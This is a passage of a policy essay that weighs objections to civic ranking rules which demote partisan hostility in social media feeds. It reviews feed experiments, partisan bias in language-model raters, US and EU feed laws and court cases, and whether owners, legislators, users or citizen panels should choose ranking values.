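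Letting users choose would answer much of the objection, but it could limit what the rule achieves, because the people who choose a less hostile feed may already be the least hostile. But the rule may work best on fairly moderate people anyway. In Jia and colleagues' second experiment, hand-rated downranking reduced animosity by 0.44 standard deviations among weak partisans and by a statistically insignificant 0.18 among strong ones. These results were exploratory, but they suggest that even a compulsory civic feed might do little for the angriest users.

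The charge of manipulation is therefore strongest against a civic rule that users don't know about and can't turn off, but it doesn't justify keeping engagement ranking.

### "It burdens one party more"

This objection can mean that a rule changes one party's supporters more than the other's, or that it demotes more of one party's posts. Either can be true without the other. For example, a rule could warm the feelings of Democrats and Republicans by two degrees each even if most of the posts it demotes come from one party.

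The evidence about effects on readers is fairly reassuring. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects on Democrats and Republicans, and neither did Jia and colleagues in their second experiment. But the participants in Piccardi and colleagues' two experiments included 831 Democrats and only 425 Republicans in total. The overall effect was about two degrees, so they could easily have missed a one-degree difference between the parties.

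There is less evidence about whose posts such a rule demotes. Before Piccardi and colleagues changed any feeds, 34.25% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds counted as AAPA, against 28.54% in Democrats' feeds. The rule would have demoted about six more of every 100 political posts in Republicans' feeds than in Democrats'. These figures are grouped by the reader's party, so they don't show who wrote the posts. Some of the hostile posts in a Republican's feed may come from Democrats.

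In *F\*\*\* You Biden*, Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) studied 261,501 original posts and 2.4 million direct replies on X from the 2024 presidential campaign. They used GPT-4o-mini to label the politics of each post and Google's Perspective software to score its toxicity from 0 to 1. The median score was 0.144 for Republican-leaning posts and 0.129 for Democratic-leaning ones. With so many posts, the difference was statistically significant, but it was tiny. A random Republican-leaning post would be more toxic than a random Democratic-leaning one about 50.7% of the time, ignoring ties.

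This suggests that a toxicity score would treat typical posts from the two sides almost alike. But a downranking rule acts mainly on the worst posts, and two groups with similar median toxicity scores can have quite different numbers of highly toxic posts. Toxicity also differs from AAPA. A calm post supporting political violence might have a low toxicity score, while an obscene joke might have a high one.

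The imbalance was much larger for replies. Median toxicity was 0.263 when Democrats replied to Republican posts and 0.237 when Republicans replied to Democratic ones, but the dataset contained 205,607 of the Democrats' replies and 756,671 of the Republicans'. If a platform demoted the most toxic 10% of each group, it would demote about 20,600 Democratic replies and 75,700 Republican ones. The two bridging rules in the Challenge reordered comments as well as posts, so such an imbalance could matter in practice.

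A rule that demotes the same share of each side's posts can demote more posts from one side than the other. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) describes a dataset of roughly 726,000 posts, of which 49.7% leaned right, 17.1% leaned left and 15.2% were toxic. Suppose that 15.2% of each side's posts were toxic. For every 100,000 posts in the dataset, a rule that demoted every toxic post and no others would demote about 7,550 right-leaning posts and 2,600 left-leaning ones. The right would have nearly three times as many posts demoted, but the ratio of right-leaning to left-leaning posts among those left alone would be the same as before. To demote only 2,600 from each side, the platform would have to ignore about two-thirds of the toxic right-leaning posts.

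Equal rates for equally hostile posts seem fairer, because the platform applies one standard to everyone. If one side writes hostile posts more often, it will lose more of them. But this defence works only if the score measures hostility alone. If a party's name or favourite vocabulary also affects the score, the platform penalises that party's supporters for something other than their behaviour.

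There is good reason to check language models for this. Vallejo Vera and Driggers showed each model statements from Austrian election manifestos, first without a party label and then with each of four labels. The wording was otherwise the same, as in "We [Greens] stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". Adding the label of the left-wing Greens made a model 13.9 percentage points more likely to rate a statement as positive about immigration. The label of the far-right Freedom Party made it 17.2 points more likely to rate the statement as negative. Human raters in the original experiment also responded to these two labels, but not to those of the two centrist parties, while the models also responded to the centre-left label.

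This may not always be a mistake. "Modern and objective" is vague, and knowing who wrote it helps a reader guess what it means. But the same tendency would be a serious fault in a hostility score if it made an insult rate as worse when it came from one party than when the identical insult came from another. The experiment doesn't show that this happens, because it tested attitudes to immigration, used models from 2024 and earlier, and covered parties that American platforms rarely have to rate.

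*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) discusses a 2025 experiment by Germani and Spitale in which a model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the researchers attributed the statement to "a person from China". The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the Chinese government's position. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* interprets this as evidence that models react to a mismatch between a speaker and a view, and not simply that they are biased against Chinese speakers. A hostility rater that reacts in the same way might misjudge people who criticise their own party.

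*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers gave models left- or right-leaning personas and asked them to detect hate speech. The small model Llama-3.1-8B flagged more posts with left-leaning personas than with right-leaning ones, whichever party the posts attacked. In larger models, the differences between personas depended in a more complicated way on which party the posts attacked. The experiment shows that instructions can tilt a model's ratings, so outsiders would want to see the instructions a platform gives its rater, even though no platform would openly tell it to be partisan.

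Hiding party names from the rater might not be enough, because a model could infer the party from the rest of the text. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) analysed how a language model represents 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. A single direction in the model's internal activity separated the parties' tweets well enough to identify the Republican one in 94.5% of random pairs containing one tweet from each party. Changing the activity along that direction also shifted what the model wrote. This doesn't show that the model would rate the parties' hostility unfairly, since recognising that a tweet sounds Republican is different from rating it more harshly.

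A platform could test for bias by swapping the parties and politicians mentioned in several hundred posts and checking whether the model's scores change. It could also compare the model with human raters separately for each party, since good overall accuracy may hide poor accuracy for one party. Suppose each party writes 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hostile. The model catches 80 of the hostile posts from each party, but it also wrongly flags 45 harmless posts from one party and 90 from the other. It has classified more than 91% of all posts correctly, but it has flagged 125 posts from one party and 170 from the other, although both wrote the same number of hostile posts.

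Human raters can be partisan too, so a platform would need raters from both parties and a way to handle their disagreements. Jia and colleagues add that a model may misunderstand the language of a particular community, and warn that civic objectives could affect communities unevenly. Comparing Democrats with Republicans might not reveal those uneven effects.

Demoting more posts from one group than another is not enough reason to reject a civic rule, just as benefiting some groups more than others is not enough reason to reject chronological order. Higher error rates for one group are a much more serious objection. The argument that no feed is neutral doesn't excuse this difference, because a platform can measure and often reduce it.

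### "Less animosity is not always better"

Suppose a state's ruling party closes polling stations in neighbourhoods that vote for its opponents. A resident writes that the people who did this are cheats, that nobody can trust the party's voters, and that she won't have any of those voters in her house. Another user calmly replies that the closures were smart politics.

Piccardi and colleagues' rule is meant to protect democracy, but on X it would probably have moved the first post, the victim's angry one, down and left the second, which defends the abuse, in place. The first post expresses partisan animosity, social distrust and social distance, and a model might well add biased evaluation of facts, which makes four factors. The second supports an undemocratic practice and perhaps undemocratic candidates, which makes two at most.

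This is an invented case, and a better rule could avoid it. A platform could demote any post that clearly supports political violence or election-rigging, and require more evidence before demoting a merely angry one. But such a rule might do less to reduce animosity, because the posts that most clearly threaten democracy may not be the ones that make people colder towards the other party. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that people felt colder towards the other party at the end of the study when a larger share of the political posts they saw expressed partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisan cooperation or biased evaluation of facts. They didn't report the same for posts supporting violence or undemocratic practices. Such posts are rare and the analysis is only correlational, so they may still have an effect.

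Jia and colleagues accept the general point. They write that anger "may be appropriate in the face of injustice", and that protest and debate are a critical part of politics. They propose balancing several values instead of maximising one. That is sensible, but someone must still decide how much justified anger a feed should contain, and a model can't classify anger as justified without relying on a judgement about the dispute.

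Daniel Kreiss and Shannon McGregor, who study political communication, criticize research on polarization more broadly, arguing that treating division itself as the problem can lead people to neglect inequality. A movement for racial equality may increase polarization because it challenges people who benefit from the existing order. A measure of hostility would record the conflict but not what it was about, and a feed that minimised hostility might help whichever side was content with the status quo.

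The philosopher Nancy Fraser's work, which Bernstein and colleagues discuss, gives another reason to worry about inequality. In a traditional view associated with Jürgen Habermas, democracy thrives when citizens debate in a shared public sphere. Fraser replied that marginalised groups don't have equal access to that sphere, so they form "counterpublics" where they can gather and speak out. Engagement ranking may help counterpublics form, whereas a rule that promotes posts likely to please both parties could make it harder for a small group with an unpopular complaint to be heard.

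Stray and colleagues partly answer this objection. They say they aim to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it, and they cite "agonistic" theories of democracy, which treat conflict as a permanent and legitimate part of politics. Most of their rules also promoted qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning instead of looking for hostile posts. This avoids marking particular people's anger as bad, but it still rewards a calm tone, and it is easier to be curious about a policy that doesn't threaten you.

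None of this shows that partisan hostility is usually justified. Much of it is name-calling that helps nobody, and its targets are often members of marginalised groups. But the critic thinks the civic rule has the wrong values and isn't asking for a feed without values, so the claim that every feed embeds values doesn't answer the objection.

### Does reducing animosity protect democracy?

Supporters of civic ranking often say another reason to reduce animosity is that people who hate the other party may tolerate attacks on democracy to keep it out of power. Stray and colleagues write that affective polarization weakens support for democratic norms, reduces social trust and can lead to political violence. They cite surveys by Kingzette and colleagues (2021) suggesting that strongly polarized Americans support constitutional limits on power mainly when the other party is in office.

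These surveys can't show that animosity causes people to abandon democratic norms. Both might result from following partisan leaders, for example. Experiments that change people's feelings test this better, and their results have been less encouraging. In a 2023 paper, David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood concluded that affective polarization may not undermine democratic norms or accountability. Changing how people felt about the other party had no noticeable effect on their support for democratic norms. Jan Voelkel and other researchers similarly found that established ways of reducing affective polarization did not reliably reduce support for undemocratic candidates or partisan violence.

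Voelkel and colleagues later tested 25 treatments, in the study from which Jia and colleagues took their measure. Nearly all the treatments reduced partisan animosity, but far fewer reduced support for undemocratic practices, which also suggests that the two problems need different solutions.

The feed experiments mostly fit this pattern:

| Experiment | Feelings towards the parties | Democratic and social attitudes |
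|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Less animosity than with the engagement feed | No significant change in support for undemocratic practices |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Warmer towards the other party | No significant change in the other seven AAPA attitudes after correction for multiple tests |
| Stray and colleagues | Slightly less polarization | No significant change in support for partisan violence; trust in people up 1.7 points out of 100 |

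Before the correction, Piccardi and colleagues found two changes in the expected direction. People who saw fewer AAPA posts became less biased about politicized facts, and people who saw more became more opposed to bipartisan cooperation. The increase in trust that Stray and colleagues found is also encouraging, since distrust of people in general is one of the eight AAPA attitudes. But trust was a secondary outcome among many, so the finding needs to be replicated.

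These results don't show that animosity is harmless to democracy. The experiments briefly changed people's feelings by a few degrees, whereas the fear is that decades of growing hostility will change what voters tolerate. Politicians may also respond to a hostile electorate in ways that a survey of voters can't detect. Still, a platform can't assume that higher thermometer ratings among its users mean it has protected democracy.

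The warmer feelings may also not last. A 2025 review by Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood found that attempts to reduce partisan animosity shifted ratings by an average of 5.4 degrees, according to Stray and colleagues. But most of these attempts were single sessions, and the reviewers were seriously concerned that the effects might not last or reach enough people. A platform can leave a ranking rule running for every user, so even a small effect may be worth more than that of a one-off exercise, though this doesn't establish that the effect is worth having.

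A platform could defend its civic objective more modestly by arguing that contempt between neighbours is bad in itself, as Hartman and colleagues believe. A rule that reduces contempt would then do some good even if nobody's view of elections changes. This defence requires less evidence but makes the objective harder to justify to people who think their contempt is deserved. A platform that mainly wants to protect democracy would do better to directly target support for violence and election-rigging, and to judge the rule by whether those attitudes change.

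| Objection | Effect of the no-neutral-baseline argument | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| It is not neutral | Defeats it as a defence of engagement ranking | A civic rule still needs its own justification, and may be less neutral in some respects |
| It judges what people say | Weakens it for engagement ranking, but hardly at all for chronological order | Chronological order is more predictable and easier to check |
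| It manipulates people's feelings | Shows that other feeds influence people too | Aiming at attitudes is different, especially without disclosure and consent |
| It burdens one party more | Shows that unequal effects are not unique to civic rules | The platform has to test whether its score makes more mistakes about one party |
| Less animosity is not always better | None | Some anger is justified, and the benefit to democracy is unproven |

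## Who gets to choose the ranking rule

The argument that feeds have no neutral baseline shows at most that somebody has to choose a feed's values, not who should choose them. Similarly, every busy road needs a speed limit, but it doesn't follow that car manufacturers should set it. Someone can therefore want less partisan contempt in their feed and still object to Meta or Congress deciding how much less.

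The main candidates are platform owners, legislators, individual users and panels of citizens. At the moment, owners make most of the choices.

### Platform owners

A company knows how its own feed works and can correct a bad rule within days. It also has some reason to keep users happy, since they can leave. People already accept this kind of authority at newspapers, where the owner, not the readers, appoints the editor who picks the front page.

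Leaving a social network can mean losing touch with friends, unlike switching newspapers. A personalised feed is also harder for outsiders to inspect than a front page, because only one person sees it. A company's interests can differ from the public's, as when Facebook cancelled its downranking of posts considered "bad for the world" because people used the service less. An owner can also use the tools that quietly demote insults to demote criticism of the owner.

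American law nevertheless gives owners considerable protection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a trade group whose members include Meta and YouTube challenged Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove posts or rank them lower. The US Supreme Court returned both cases to the lower courts, which had not considered everything the laws covered, without deciding whether either law was constitutional. But the majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards, and that a state can't override those choices to create what it considers a better balance of views. Meta (2025) relied on this in a complaint against California, quoting the Court's view that the First Amendment protects an "edited compilation" of other people's expression.

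This makes it hard for an American legislature to impose a civic objective. A law ordering X to demote partisan hostility would presumably face the same objection as the Texas law, but X could adopt the rule voluntarily.

The justices left open whether governments can regulate algorithms that respond "solely to how users act online". *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by 16 experts for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, notes that the decision may still allow some regulation of this kind. Engagement ranking is at least close to that description. Justice Amy Coney Barrett added in a separate opinion that the link between human judgment and a feed may weaken when companies leave decisions to technology.

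### Laws that already choose a baseline

Legislators have an advantage over platform owners because voters can remove them and their laws can bind every platform at once. But they have a conflict of interest, since a governing party that defines "hostile" speech could include attacks on itself. The main laws on feeds avoid this danger by regulating the use of personal data rather than specifying which opinions or tones should rank highly.

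The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million EU users to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. Platforms have generally met this requirement with feeds that sort posts by time or by very general information about users. But they don't have to make such a feed the default, and Moehring and colleagues report that the alternatives are often hard to find and little used.

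California and New York reverse the default, but only for minors. California's SB 976 defines an "addictive feed" as one that selects or prioritises users' posts based at least partly on information about the user or the user's device. A platform needs a parent's consent to show one to a child. The companies that oppose the law call it a "personalized feed".

New York's similar SAFE for Kids Act covers services that get at least 20% of their user activity from such feeds, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026). *NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules* (2026) reports that NetChoice challenged the act in federal court on 23 November, partly because adults would have to prove their age to keep their personalised feeds.

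| | EU Digital Services Act | California SB 976 | New York SAFE for Kids Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose feeds? | All users of the largest platforms | Minors | Minors |
| Who has to act to change the feed? | A user who wants one without profiling | A parent who wants to allow a personalised one | A parent who wants to allow a personalised one |
| Status in late 2026 | In force for the largest platforms since 2023 | Companies' appeal pending in October; age-check duty starts on 1 January 2027 | Takes effect on 25 January 2027 unless a court blocks it |

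Starting in 2027, California's restriction will extend to all users except those a platform has reasonably determined to be adults, according to MediaPost's *Tech Group Presses To Block Calif. Restrictions On Social Media Feeds*.

All three laws treat a feed that isn't personalized as the safe baseline, but such a feed need not be neutral or chronological. A platform could apparently satisfy all three by showing everyone the day's most-liked posts, which would rank posts by engagement without using anyone's personal data. It could probably also rank posts by a hostility score, since a post's score wouldn't depend on who was reading. The laws therefore leave platforms a great deal of room to rank by engagement or civic values, provided the ranking isn't personalized.

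### Whether engagement ranking is expression

The California law has become the main test of the question *Moody* left open. In 2024 a federal district court refused to block the law's restrictions on personalised feeds, and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals largely agreed in 2025. The appeals judges described a spectrum, from feeds that express a platform's own message to feeds that reflect users' "revealed preferences" back to them. Judges would need evidence about each company's feed to place it on that spectrum. Google, Meta and TikTok then brought their own cases.

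On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the companies in his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The companies had argued that their feeds conveyed a message. YouTube said its message was that the user would probably find the videos "interesting and enriching". Davila replied that a prediction of what will keep someone engaged is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He was not persuaded that employees had expressed something by choosing engagement as the goal. He also treated chronological order as non-expressive, citing Justice Samuel Alito's opinion in *Moody*, which was not the majority opinion.

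The privacy organisation EPIC and a group of law and technology scholars had similarly argued in a brief that the companies were profiling children's behaviour, not expressing anything (EPIC, 2026).

The ruling is compatible with the claim that engagement ranking embeds values, because a choice can rest on a value without communicating one. A baker who makes more of whatever sold best yesterday evidently cares about sales, but customers can't tell from the shop window which bread the baker admires.

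Under the ruling, a company that openly promotes respectful argument may have a stronger claim to constitutional protection than one that predicts clicks, because its message is clearer. American legislators might therefore find it easier to restrict engagement ranking than to restrict a civic rule that a platform has chosen for itself.

The outcome could still change, because Davila decided only that the companies were unlikely to win on the evidence so far. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that the state was defending its law before the Ninth Circuit in October. The "mirror" description is incomplete for platforms that mix predictions with their own rules. TikTok, for example, told the court that its feed conveys that the content is "consistent with our values".

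### A false choice between two feeds

Moehring and colleagues think legislators have focused too much on chronological and impersonal feeds. Lawmakers in 35 American states introduced more than 75 bills about social media algorithms in 2023 and 2024. Many assumed that users must choose between today's default and a feed with no personalisation, which *Better Feeds* calls a "false choice". Personalisation can also serve other aims, such as helping someone find posts in their own language or on subjects they have asked to see.

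The report proposes that platforms optimise for "long-term value to users", meaning what people want on reflection. Companies could measure this with surveys, explicit settings or predictions based on either. The main proposals for the United States are:

- Platforms would publish their data sources, the rough importance of each factor in the ranking, and the measures they use to judge their product teams.
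- They would offer a choice of ranking systems, at least one of which aims at long-term value, and respect users' requests to see or block types of post.
- Minors would get a long-term-value feed by default.
- Some users would keep the old design for at least 12 months after each change, so that the company could measure slow effects. Independent auditors would check these "holdout" experiments, and the company would publish the overall results.

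There is some evidence that long tests matter. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Jonathan Stray and Ravi Iyer, who both later contributed to *Better Feeds*. Stray described a 2019 Facebook experiment that removed the feed's scores for things like clickbait and authoritativeness. People ended up using the platform less, but Iyer, a former Meta employee, said the benefit of keeping the scores took two years to show. A two-week test would have led to the wrong conclusion.

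The four proposals divide authority sensibly. The company decides how to pursue long-term value, users can pick another system, and outsiders can check what happened. The best proposal is probably to publish the measures used to judge product teams, because engineers who are rewarded only for raising engagement will tend to pursue it, whatever the company promises publicly. But American courts may limit such disclosure. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making platforms report their policies on categories such as hate speech.

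"False choice" is right about what platforms can build, but simple feeds are still useful. A regulator can check chronological order far more easily than long-term value, which each company would define for itself. Moehring and colleagues also want a platform to fall back on an impersonal feed if it doesn't know enough about what benefits minors in the long run.

Long-term value to users is not a civic objective either. A committed partisan might think carefully and still want a feed full of attacks on the other party.

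### Letting users set the weights

If people disagree about values, a platform could let each user choose the ranking rule for their own feed. This respects both people who think partisan contempt is justified and people who want less of it, without imposing one answer on everyone.

*Alexandria* shows how it could work on X. Its designers collected 145 values from six sources, including three classic frameworks from psychology and a study of Reddit communities. They kept the 111 that a reader could identify in a single post, then merged those that usually appeared together, which left 78, ranging from "Wisdom" to "Adding humor".

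Users can raise or lower any value, with a weight between −1 and 1. A browser extension collects about 70 posts from the "For You" feed, and a language model rates each post 0, 1 or 2 for each value the user has selected, where 2 means that the post strongly reflects it. The extension then calculates

score = Σ rᵥ·wᵥ

where rᵥ is the post's rating for value v and wᵥ is the user's weight. This has the same form as the engagement formula, except that ratings for values replace predicted actions and the user sets the weights.

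Suppose a user gives humour a weight of 1 and informativeness 0.5, and is unsure how much to penalise offensive content:

| Post | Humour | Informativeness | Offensive content | Score if offensive content has weight −0.4 | Score if it has weight −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joke mocking the other party | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| A local news report | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The joke ranks first with the milder penalty and second with the stronger one. The user has to make the same kind of decision that X's engineers make when they set the weight of a reply, but doesn't have the engineers' data on what each change does.

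The model agreed with human raters 81.2% of the time about whether a value was present. In interviews, 10 of 12 people preferred the full library to a shorter list from one source, though they had all tried the shorter list first. In a larger experiment with 257 people, the 44 who had the full library used almost half of its values on average. Many wanted specific distinctions between values. People who had only one of the shorter lists gave "Equality" an average weight of 0.50, while those with the full library gave it 0.07, perhaps because they could choose "Tolerance" or "Care, compassion, empathy" instead.

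*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller set, the 19 basic values of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with values that tend to conflict, such as achievement and caring, on opposite sides. A language model rates each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and the system again multiplies the ratings by weights and adds up the results. If tradition has a weight of 1 and personal security 0.25, a security rating of 4 adds as much to a post's score as a tradition rating of 1.

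The researchers tested whether people could tell a feed ranked by values from one in X's order. Participants saw both feeds, unlabelled and made from their own X posts, and had to say which was which. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| How the researchers set the weights | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One value, taken from the participant's answers to a questionnaire | 76.1% |
| One value, which the participant adjusted | 72.6% |
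| Two or more values, which the participant adjusted | 61.5% |

Sliders therefore change a feed in ways people can see, but the changes are harder to recognise when people use several sliders at once. Recognition also depended on the value. People identified 89.7% of feeds ranked by caring but only 47.1% of those ranked by avoiding upsetting or harming others, arguably the closest of the 19 values to reducing hostility. The second figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 17 feeds.

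Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also found that pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in X's own ranking. This gives some support to Bernstein and colleagues' claim that engagement ranking serves enjoyment and stimulation. But the model did worse than individual human raters on three values, including pleasure and novelty. The study also had no chronological feed for comparison, so the result can't show that ranking made these values prominent.

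Neither project tested whether people were happier or less hostile after weeks of use. Both also reranked only posts that X had already selected, so the company still decided which posts could appear. *Alexandria* had to leave out "Diversity of Content" because no single post can be diverse. A user who wants to hear from both parties therefore can't ask for that through a system that weights each post separately.

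Designers still make choices in such systems, including which values to list and which to show first. California's parental consent rule for minors exempts feeds in which a user has expressly asked to see or prioritise particular posts or authors, but it isn't clear that a slider for "Tolerance" would count. If it doesn't, a 15-year-old would need a parent's consent to rank a feed by their own values.

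### Most people keep the default

Stray told Hendrix that only 1% or 2% of people use the controls platforms give them. More people use simple, prominent choices, but when the 2023 X experiment began, 76% of participants were still on the default feed.

Piccardi and colleagues tested a downranking rule that made people 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party. If a platform offered this rule as an option, 2% of users switched it on and the effect was the same for them, average warmth across all users would rise by about 0.04 degrees. If the platform made the rule the default and 76% kept it, the average would rise by 1.6 degrees. Whoever sets the default therefore has far more influence than whoever designs the alternatives, and user choice alone doesn't settle what the default should be.

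A platform could ask everyone to choose a ranking rule when they sign up, which Moehring and colleagues suggest is one good time to ask. But many people would probably accept whichever option came first, and asking at all is a form of choice architecture.

Even if everyone chose carefully, their choices might not make society less hostile. A driver who buys a cleaner car pays for it but barely changes the air they breathe. Likewise, someone who chooses a feed full of attacks on the other party enjoys it, but much of the harm falls on neighbours who never chose it. Politicians and journalists will also keep writing angry posts as long as most feeds reward them.

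*Alexandria*'s designers acknowledge a related risk that people will select only values that match their politics. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a user's settings can depart from everyone else's. For instance, a platform might stop anyone from setting tolerance below the tenth percentile of all users. They haven't tested this, and someone would have to justify the cutoff to the users whose choices it overrides.

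### Choosing values together

A panel of citizens could choose the ranking rule. If a platform selected a few hundred users by lottery, gave them time and evidence, and asked them to agree on a default, their choice would represent the public better than one made by engineers. The panel's members wouldn't need to win elections or sell advertising. However, they could still defer to whoever picked the experts and wrote the briefing papers, and people outside the panel couldn't vote its members out.

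Moehring and colleagues mention such deliberation as one way to identify long-term value, and cite a chatbot experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024). About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for the chatbot's behaviour. The researchers trained one model on principles with broad support across groups with different opinions, and another on principles written by the AI company Anthropic. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

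This shows that a company can turn public votes into a working system without making it noticeably worse. The evidence is only indirect for feeds, because a panel choosing a ranking rule would have to weigh civic aims against people's enjoyment and the platform's income. In the feed experiments on partisan animosity, researchers chose the rules themselves, sometimes with help from a panel of academics.

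Some platforms already have features, such as Community Notes, that let users write notes adding context to a post. The system displays a note when people who usually disagree both find it helpful. This is an example of "bridging", and a platform could rank posts in a similar way. But the company chose agreement across divides as the test, and users collectively decide only which notes pass it.

Averaging everyone's preferred weights would be simpler, but it works badly for values people disagree about. If 60 users out of 100 give tradition a weight of 1 and the other 40 give it −1, the average is 0.2, which satisfies neither group. *Alexandria*'s results hint at this problem. Among people with the full library, only 23 of the 78 values had an average weight clearly different from zero, partly because the group was small. People consistently favoured values such as cheerfulness, usefulness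 and honesty, and wanted less spam. A default based on these shared preferences would upset few people, but it would not settle how much partisan anger a feed should contain.

A panel could at least argue about that question and reach a decision. But the decision would carry little authority if Meta could drop the panel's rule as soon as daily use fell, because Meta would still be choosing the rule.
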